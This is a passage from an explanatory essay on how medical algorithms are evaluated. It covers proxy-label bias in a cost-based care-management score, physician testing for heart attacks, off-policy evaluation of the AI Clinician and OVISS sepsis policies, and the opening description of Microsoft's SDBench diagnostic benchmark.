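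The score predicted spending well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a hospital that checked the predictions against its bills would have found almost nothing wrong.

### First on cost, last on illness

In an invented example, a programme has two places and four candidates. Ann and Ben live near a hospital and see specialists often, while Cara and Dev struggle to get appointments.

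| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Spending next year |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | $30,000 |
| Ben | 3 | $26,000 |
| Cara | 6 | $20,000 |
| Dev | 5 | $14,000 |

Model A predicts spending perfectly and picks Ann and Ben. Model B predicts illness and picks Cara and Dev. Model C, a mixture of the two, picks Ben and Cara. If the evaluator counts the spending of the patients each model picks, A comes first with $56,000, followed by C with $46,000 and B with $34,000. If the evaluator counts their illnesses, B comes first with 11, followed by C with 9 and A with 5. More data or a better learning method couldn't improve A, because it already predicts spending perfectly.

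Obermeyer and colleagues found the same reversal in real records. They trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

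| Trained to predict | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the outcome it was trained on better than the other models did. The cost model was the worst at predicting chronic conditions. The differences in predictive performance were modest, but the proportion of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high when the model was trained to predict chronic conditions instead of costs.

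Obermeyer and colleagues' best-known estimate is that removing the racial gap in health at a given score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital would get by retraining a model.

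The developers had reasons to choose cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers already hold clean records of spending. But care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a payer who cared only about money should therefore have preferred to predict avoidable costs, which would also have selected more Black patients.

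The count of chronic conditions can also understate illness, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis from substandard care among the common sources of biased medical data. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap at a given score was wider than 4.8 against 3.8 conditions. The count also doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, but a moderately ill patient who keeps missing medication might gain more from a nurse's calls than a very ill patient who already has excellent care.

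### How the doctors compared

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the patients who enrolled with those whom several simulated rules would have selected. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and each rule selected the same number of patients.

| How the places go | Share of all chronic conditions | Share of all costs | Black patients |
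|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 2.9% | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 3.4% | 4.4% | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 6.4% | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 7.6% | 6.7% | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment captured about as much illness as a random draw from patients with similar scores, and included only slightly more Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the software's bias, far less than changing its target would. The cost model also found more illness than actual enrolment did (4.7% against 3.3%), so on these numbers the algorithm outperformed the human process even though it was predicting the wrong target, cost.

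This comparison is weaker evidence against doctors than it looks. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home, limits that the simulated rules ignored. Nobody had asked the doctors to maximise the number of chronic conditions in the programme. They may have favoured patients who seemed likely to answer the phone and follow a plan, which would be a sensible goal that the comparison leaves out. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a hospital wanting more of its sickest patients in the programme shouldn't count on doctors' discretion to make up for a score that ranks patients by cost.

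### Testing for heart attack

Two of the same researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, moved from enrolment to the diagnosis of heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). A heart attack usually begins when a blockage in a coronary artery cuts off blood to part of the heart. Some patients arrive at the emergency department with crushing chest pain, others with only nausea or shortness of breath. If the first checks are inconclusive, a doctor can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a specialist threads a tube to the heart to look for the blockage. A stent or bypass surgery can then restore blood flow.

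These tests are expensive, carry some risk and often find nothing to treat. Obermeyer and Mullainathan's slides for a later talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, put the share of wasted tests at up to 90%, yet missed heart attacks are still a leading cause of malpractice claims.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested. The model used information available during the emergency visit to predict whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. They then applied it to patients who were not in the training data and looked for cases where the doctors' decisions did not match the predicted risk.

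Over-testing was easier to establish than under-testing, because the tested patients' results were on record. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. If the doctors had noticed warning signs that were missing from the model's data, these patients should have turned out to need treatment more often than the model predicted.

Under-testing is harder to show because no one knows what a test would have found in a patient who never had one, a problem known as selective labels. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore followed untested patients after they left the emergency department and counted later heart attacks, other serious cardiac events and deaths. Among the untested patients whom the model rated as high risk, these outcomes were common enough to warrant a test under clinical guidelines.

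A bad outcome after a missed test doesn't prove that the test would have helped. The doctor may have known that the patient was too frail for surgery, or the patient may have died of something else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared shifts, much as the New York bail study compared judges. Some emergency teams test more readily than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing had better outcomes, while low-risk patients had no detectable benefit. Extra testing appeared to do little good on average, because the average combined the few patients who needed it with the many who didn't.

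This evidence is stronger than an accuracy comparison because it measures what happened to patients when doctors tested more. It still depends on the assumption that busy and quiet shifts, or cautious and relaxed teams, differ mainly in how much they test, but a team that tests more might also be better at treating heart attacks.

### What a test is worth

Whether doctors test too much or too little depends on how much a hospital or insurer will pay for an extra year of life. Mullainathan and Obermeyer convert each group's test results into a cost per life-year, and in their appendix they compare this approach with clinical guidelines based on the rate of adverse events.

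Suppose a test costs $4,000, treatment costs $20,000, and each treated patient gains one year of life. Doctors test 100 low-risk patients, of whom 2 have a treatable blockage, and 100 high-risk patients, of whom 10 do. Testing and treating the low-risk group costs $440,000 and gains two years of life, or $220,000 per life-year. The high-risk group costs $600,000 and gains ten years, or $60,000 per life-year. The average across both groups is about $87,000 per life-year. An insurer willing to pay $100,000 per life-year would approve all the tests if it looked only at the average, even though testing the low-risk group costs more than twice its limit for each life-year gained.

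Suppose that another 100 patients with a 10% risk go home untested. If a life-year is worth $100,000, the doctors are over-testing some patients and under-testing others. At $250,000, all the tests they ran were worthwhile, and their only mistake is under-testing. At $50,000, none of the tests were worthwhile, and their only mistake is over-testing. Placing a higher value on life makes a miss worse relative to a false alarm, which lowers the loss ratio ℓ.

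If the doctors moved the 100 tests from the low-risk patients to the untested high-risk ones, they would find ten blockages instead of two. The eight extra treatments would cost $160,000 and gain eight years of life, so the switch is worthwhile if a year of life is worth more than $20,000. This criticism of the doctors therefore holds under almost any valuation. Critics who reject every figure in the cost-effectiveness calculation would still have to explain why doctors should test the lower-risk group first. They could argue that the model ranked the patients wrongly, but the later outcomes make this difficult to maintain for the groups as a whole.

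Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that financial incentives can't easily explain why doctors test low-risk patients too often and high-risk patients too rarely, since a hospital paid for each test would also gain from testing high-risk patients. A crude remedy such as paying less for tests could also do harm, because doctors might test fewer high-risk patients too.

The heart attack model has a proxy problem too. Its target depends on a cardiologist's decision to treat, and cardiologists may put stents in patients who don't benefit from them. In the slides, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask which variable an AI is predicting when it predicts a heart attack. It could be troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, or a particular pattern on an electrocardiogram. They suggest working out what data researchers would collect with an unlimited budget, and looking at how drug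 trials define the same condition.

### The general problem of proxies

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes what the two hospital studies have in common. Doctors reason about things that no database records directly, such as how much care a patient needs. Developers therefore choose a proxy, such as the patient's bills, and train a model to predict it. The usual test on fresh data checks how well the model predicts bills, but not whether bills measure need.

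Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which the recorded outcome can mislead:

- **Measurement error:** the record differs systematically from the thing that matters, as spending differs from need.
- **Intervention effects:** past decisions changed the outcome, so a patient whom good treatment kept well looks as if they never needed it.
- **Selective labels:** some outcomes are missing, as with jailed defendants and untested patients.
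- **Selection bias:** earlier decision-makers treated some kinds of people differently, so the data over-represent some groups and under-represent others.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked grey.

Measurement error can arise in any task, but the other four problems arise only when the decision can affect the outcome. This is true of most decisions worth automating and untrue of many laboratory tasks. For example, when people estimate the number of jellybeans in a jar, their guesses don't change the number of beans.

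Researchers rarely test for these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who made decisions with the help of a predictive model. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the recorded outcome was the real goal, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision didn't affect the outcome. A person who pursues the real goal in such an experiment can score worse for it. For example, if a doctor picks Cara over Ann and the evaluator scores by spending, the better choice counts as an error.

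One check, the "Oracle Test", needs no data. In this test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. In the care programme, selecting patients by a perfect forecast of their bills would still miss sick people who get little care. Evaluators can also train a model on one proxy and test it against several others that experts consider reasonable, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their three targets. Evaluators should also break the results down by group, because those models differed much less in overall performance than in the number of Black patients they selected.

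Adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while making its ranking of patients less accurate for the real outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the care programme to examine which inputs a model should have when its target is only a proxy. Suppose two patients had equal bills last year and one lives next to a clinic. That patient will probably spend more next year because visits are easy. But easy visits also account for part of last year's bill, so the same patient is probably the healthier of the two. If distance to the clinic is added to the model, it will predict spending better but find fewer of the sick patients.

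### Doctors follow proxies too

Doctors can't observe need or a blocked artery directly either, so they rely on substitutes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency doctors judged risk too simply and gave too much weight to the symptoms people associate with heart attacks, especially chest pain. A patient with unusual symptoms can miss out because a doctor relies on such a substitute, just as Cara and Dev missed out because of billing records.

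One advantage of an algorithm is that people can write down its target and change it. After the care programme study, the software's maker repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that kept the same inputs and training method but predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. Retraining thousands of doctors that quickly would probably be difficult, as would finding out exactly what each of them was trying to achieve.

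This is a good argument for algorithms whose owners let outsiders examine them. Most commercial software is proprietary, but Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target. Without that access, the health systems that bought the product might have continued to assume it worked well because its cost forecasts were accurate. A mistaken target in a popular product also skews decisions in the same direction at every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit may offset another's.

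### Whether the targets have changed

The 84% reduction came from a test on the company's data, and it is unclear whether hospitals received the corrected version. In a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the algorithm's maker, Optum, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". Optum argued that the cost model was one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, since the doctors' choices did little to change the result. According to another report in the database, New York regulators sent the company a letter telling it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study.

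*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that makes it easier to catch a bad target early, and applies it to the same three targets. The method could identify the target that produced the least bias from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients. A hospital could run a check like this before paying to train a full model, provided that the list of candidate targets includes a good one.

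Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary audit would have exposed the problem. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that it would have, if the auditor had compared scores with clinical records for each group before deployment. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. The model passes for both races when an auditor compares its scores with bills, but fails when the comparison is with illness. An auditor therefore has to decide what the programme is for before choosing a test.

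Public payment formulas raise the same issue on a larger scale. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers more for members with higher predicted spending. If a group has received too little care in the past, the formula can predict low spending for its members, and insurers then receive less money to care for them. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested two corrections on data from 4.4 million beneficiaries. One fits the formula to a fair spending target for each group, and the other adjusts the predictions afterwards. Both met the targets for minority groups without worsening the payment system's overall fit. Both are proposals, and higher payments would help patients only if insurers spent the money on their care.

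## Treating sepsis: a policy judged only on past records

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes the organs to fail, and is the main cause of death in hospitals. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with fluids given through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Too much of either can do lasting harm, and doctors disagree about the right doses. They also have to choose doses repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. Comparing a computer's choices with theirs therefore means judging a series of decisions, whereas a bail hearing or a heart test involved only one.

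In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their system, the AI Clinician, chose treatments that were on average reliably better than those of human doctors. The system had never treated anyone, and the evidence came entirely from old hospital records. One news report, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, said the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Nobody could have counted those cases directly, because the records don't show how a patient would have responded to a different dose.

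### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) that earns the most reward over a series of steps. A program can learn a game by trying moves and seeing how it scores, but trying out doses on patients would be unethical. Komorowski and colleagues instead built a simplified model of sepsis from patient records and used it to search for a policy.

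The researchers developed the model on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units across the United States. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data from around the start of sepsis, divided it into four-hour steps, and recorded 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with "none" as the lowest level of each. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. In the Boston data, survival meant being alive after 90 days. In the national data, it meant leaving hospital alive, because later deaths weren't recorded.

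The researchers next counted how often patients moved from each state to every other state after each action. If 200 patients in one state received a certain dose and 30 of them were in a particular worse state four hours later, the model would give that move a probability of 15%. An algorithm can use these probabilities to calculate the expected reward of any policy. It starts with a random policy, switches each state to the action with the highest expected reward, and repeats until no switch raises the expected reward. Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the data, which limited the program to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

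The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the national database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given them the drugs 30% of the time.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Estimating how well a policy would work from records of people who followed a different one is called off-policy evaluation. The usual approach gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. For each step in a patient's record, the evaluator divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in that state. Multiplying these ratios over all the steps gives the patient's weight, w. If R is the patient's reward, the weighted importance sampling estimate of the new policy's value is

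V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If a policy always gives its recommended dose, a patient's weight falls to zero if the clinician gave a different dose even once. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by scoring a modified version of the policy that gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and a different dose 1% of the time.

Suppose doctors make three decisions for each of 16 patients, choosing between two doses and picking each half the time. A decision that matches the AI's recommendation multiplies the weight by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98, and a decision that differs multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02.

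| Decisions matching the AI's | Patients | Deaths | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 7.76 | 97.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.078 | 2.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.03% |
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.000008 | 0.0001% |

The doctors' score is 50, the plain average over 12 survivors and 4 deaths. The AI's score is 98, almost entirely because the two patients in the top row survived. The softening keeps the other 14 patients in the sum, but they hardly affect it. If one of those two had died, the AI's score would have been 1, while the doctors' would have fallen only to 37.5.

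In the national database, the AI Clinician's median score was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. If late rewards counted as much as early ones, a score of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died. Komorowski and colleagues discounted later rewards slightly, so the implied death rate is even lower. The actual rate in those hospitals was 16.4%. Halving deaths from sepsis would be very surprising, because the researchers themselves say that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed. The score could still be right, but such a large improvement is a good reason to check which patients' records it came from.

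### How few patients counted

Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had already examined this problem with other researchers. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which they co-wrote, appeared in May 2018, some months before the AI Clinician paper. It tested a very similar sepsis policy on data from the same Boston hospital. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, doctors had treated an average of only 25 exactly as the learned policy recommended. Those 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, so they were mostly people who left intensive care within a day. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

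With so few patients, the result depended on the formula used to weight the records. Gottesman and colleagues tried four. The formulas that do not divide by the sum of the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. With a formula that does divide by that sum and also uses a model's predictions to steady the estimate, the learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors. With a formula that divides by the sum but does not use predictions, that advantage disappeared, and the policy that appeared to do best was never to give any patient fluids or vasopressors. The only records that match that policy come from patients whose doctors gave them neither treatment, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

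The same thing had happened with the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a chart in the original paper showed a policy of giving no drugs outscoring the doctors in most of the researchers' 500 models. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients but denied that this affected the AI Clinician. They argued that a system that had merely learned to match healthy, untreated people would recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

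This fairly answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy were typical, and the reply doesn't give their number. Jeter and colleagues also worried that a policy could improve its score by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases, whose deaths would then get almost no weight. The program couldn't learn to do this directly, because it was trained on the model of sepsis and not on the weighted score. But Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted score to choose the final model from the 500 candidates, which could favour a policy that happened to differ from the doctors in hard cases. When they kept the AI's policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy 500 times, the AI's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

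The original paper had a second piece of evidence, which didn't use weights. Patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate, and deaths rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of chart for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive bigger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly suggests small doses will appear to be right. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out another weakness, which is that the chart averages each patient's gap over time, so someone who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

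### Reasons the records leave out

Even with thousands of matching patients, the estimate could be wrong because of confounding by unrecorded reasons for treatment. If a doctor gives extra fluid because a patient has cold hands and mottled skin, but doesn't record those signs, and the patient dies anyway, a program trained only on the record will associate extra fluid with death. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that confounding is harder to correct in a sequence of decisions than in a single one, because each treatment affects both the patient's later condition and the doctor's later choices.

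Confounding of this kind could explain why the AI Clinician recommended less fluid. It is a less plausible explanation for the extra vasopressors, because doctors also give those to the sickest patients, so the program should have learned to avoid them too.

The policies learned in the 2018 work by Gottesman and colleagues made this kind of mistake, tending to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so an option doctors had hardly ever tried looked better than the ones they had used. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations gave it some protection against this. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched the recommended one. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen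 the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time. Even for a common treatment, the estimated effect can be confounded if doctors choose it for reasons they don't record.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of sepsis by simulating 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. This is a useful check that the model reproduces what happened under the treatment patients received. It provides little evidence about what a different treatment would have done, because a model with confounded probabilities would pass the same test.

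In another respect, the comparison favored the AI Clinician. The researchers acknowledged that it had some laboratory results before the doctors could have seen them, because the database recorded each result at the time the sample was taken. Part of the system's advantage may therefore have come from information it wouldn't have at a bedside.

The recommended treatments also depended on how the researchers grouped patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same Boston patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 states the agreement was 14%. Because two such policies would usually recommend different treatments, it is hard to say that either has found the best one.

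### Four-hour steps and a reward for survival

Vasopressors act almost at once, and blood pressure can collapse and recover well within four hours. Jeter and colleagues described how a four-hour summary can hide such an episode. A patient's pressure falls, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure returns to normal, but the summary shows a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. A program could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

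Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their system advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, trained on a small part of the data, and that one odd patient proves nothing about the original. They were right, but they also agreed that the original's four-hour steps were "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise between the detail they wanted and the data they had. The worry that such long steps hide shorter episodes therefore remains.

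The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues thought that a system rewarded only for long-term survival would never learn the basic connection between blood pressure and treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that trials had repeatedly shown that improving short-term measurements such as blood pressure or urine output can reduce long-term survival. Their position is stronger because blood pressure is only a proxy, like the medical bills in the care programme. The 2019 guidelines make the same point with the example of a system rewarded for blood pressure that causes lasting harm through excessive doses of vasopressors.

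However, a single reward at the end makes the policy much harder to evaluate. Evaluators can't tell which of a dozen decisions helped a patient survive, so they need patients whose whole sequence of treatments matches the policy's recommendations. The reward also leaves out outcomes other than survival that patients care about. The policy earns the same +100 for a patient who survives with permanent kidney failure as for one who recovers fully, so its score won't change if more of the survivors have kidney failure.

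Komorowski and colleagues called their work a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and they had asked for prospective trials from the start. But they also claimed in the paper's abstract that the AI Clinician's treatments were "on average reliably higher" in value than the doctors', a stronger claim than records alone could support.

### When to start vasopressin

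The best-known successor, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), covers a narrower decision. Doctors normally start patients in septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, on a vasopressor called norepinephrine. They may then add a second one, vasopressin, but guidelines give no firm rule on when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

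The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the outside patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would have started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors started it at 0.37. Its weighted importance sampling score was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, treatment that agreed with the policy was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

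OVISS improved on the AI Clinician by using one-hour steps, a simpler choice and data from more varied hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues also published many checks. For example, they found no link between agreement with the policy and dying in an odd rather than an even hour, which agreement could not plausibly affect.

Other checks were less reassuring. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted each component of the reward equally. It also weakened when they put less weight on later rewards, to an odds ratio of 0.91 with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Among the California patients held back for testing, the policy scored 15 points higher than the doctors, but the interval ran from −48 to 129. At the Pittsburgh hospitals, adding details of the hospital and unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval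 extending just past 1, to 1.01. These results show that the policy's measured advantage depends on choices with no obviously correct option, though none of them shows that the policy is worse than doctors.

The reward was one of those choices, and The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review written for intensive-care doctors, lists its points: −20 for death, +1 for each hour survived, +3 for an improvement in organ function, and +1 each for better lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. Without the bonuses for clinical improvement, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points, and so does one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). Few patients or families would regard these results as equally good, and the review suggests that the values look arbitrary and do not reflect patients' preferences.

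As with the AI Clinician, it was difficult to find patients whose treatment matched the policy. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour. The records also did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both agreement with the policy and death by a ratio of about 1.46. Links that strong are plausible in intensive care, where promptly removing an infected catheter or an abscess can make a large difference.

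*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, compares OVISS with earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which had put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The benefit in OVISS was therefore larger than doctors had reason to expect, though the earlier trials may have started the drug too late or in the wrong patients. The intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician (*Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*) that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

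### What randomised trials have added

A trial already under way could test part of the OVISS result. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two rules, starting with one chosen at random. Under one rule, nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Under the other, they waited until the dose reached 0.4. Doctors could depart from either rule for an individual patient. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

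Starting the drug earlier did not improve survival, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026). The gap between the trial's two thresholds was wider than the gap between the OVISS policy and the doctors, so if a lower starting dose was enough to produce the benefit in OVISS, the trial had a good chance of detecting it. A smaller benefit is still possible, because Peltan and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference in death rates of about 5.4 percentage points.

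The OVISS policy could also have an advantage over any fixed threshold. It uses the time since shock began, organ function and lactate as well as the norepinephrine dose, so it might pick out the patients who benefit from an early start. This part of the claim now needs evidence, because the simple lesson that many readers took from the study, to start vasopressin sooner, has not held up.

Past records can make a treatment policy look more effective than it is. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, November 2026) reports on 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. The death rate was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't, and the difference remained after adjustment for severity. Judged on these figures alone, the hospital's simple rule would look more effective than the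 OVISS policy. But de Nadal cautions that the patients may have differed in ways the records missed, and doctors may well find it easier to follow a protocol when the illness takes a predictable course.

The AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor has had a similar test. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors brought shock under control more often, but they had warned against relying on short-term results of this kind. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026) reviews a later randomised trial that compared restricted fluids and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid. Doctors commenting on that comparison on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal describe nearly identical outcomes and no difference in deaths by 90 days. As with vasopressin, a policy that tailors doses to each patient could still do better than either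 approach.

Neither trial let a learned policy choose anyone's treatment, so the 2018 claim remains untested in its original form. The Utah and Idaho trial offers a practical design for testing it. Hospitals could alternate months in which doctors see a policy's recommendations with months in which they don't, then compare deaths among all patients, including those whose doctors disagreed with the advice.

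## Diagnosing hard cases: how the rules for the doctors changed the margin

The sepsis researchers had to estimate how patients would have fared on doses they never received. Diagnosis is easier to score with old cases in which doctors eventually found the answer. Evaluators can give the same cases to an AI and a group of doctors, then check each diagnosis against that answer.

Microsoft ran a test of this kind on a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that it had diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. A revised study appeared in the journal Science on 22 October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the AI was more than twice as accurate as general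 physicians. The AI's score had barely changed, and the margin shrank mostly because the doctors were now allowed to look things up.

### How the test works

The New England Journal of Medicine publishes detailed case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, chosen because they are difficult and instructive. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into a test called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The person or AI making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else, whereas many earlier tests of medical AI presented all the symptoms and results at once. At each step, the diagnostician can ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

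A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when a request is specific. Asking for "blood work" is too vague, but asking for a complete blood count produces a result. A second language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. A cost estimator converts the tests into billing codes, looks up their prices in a 2023 list from a large American health system, and adds $300 for each visit to a physician.

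Doctors and AIs often order tests that the real patient never had. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, which showed people that the original doctors had not ordered those tests. Nori and colleagues therefore had it make up results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented.

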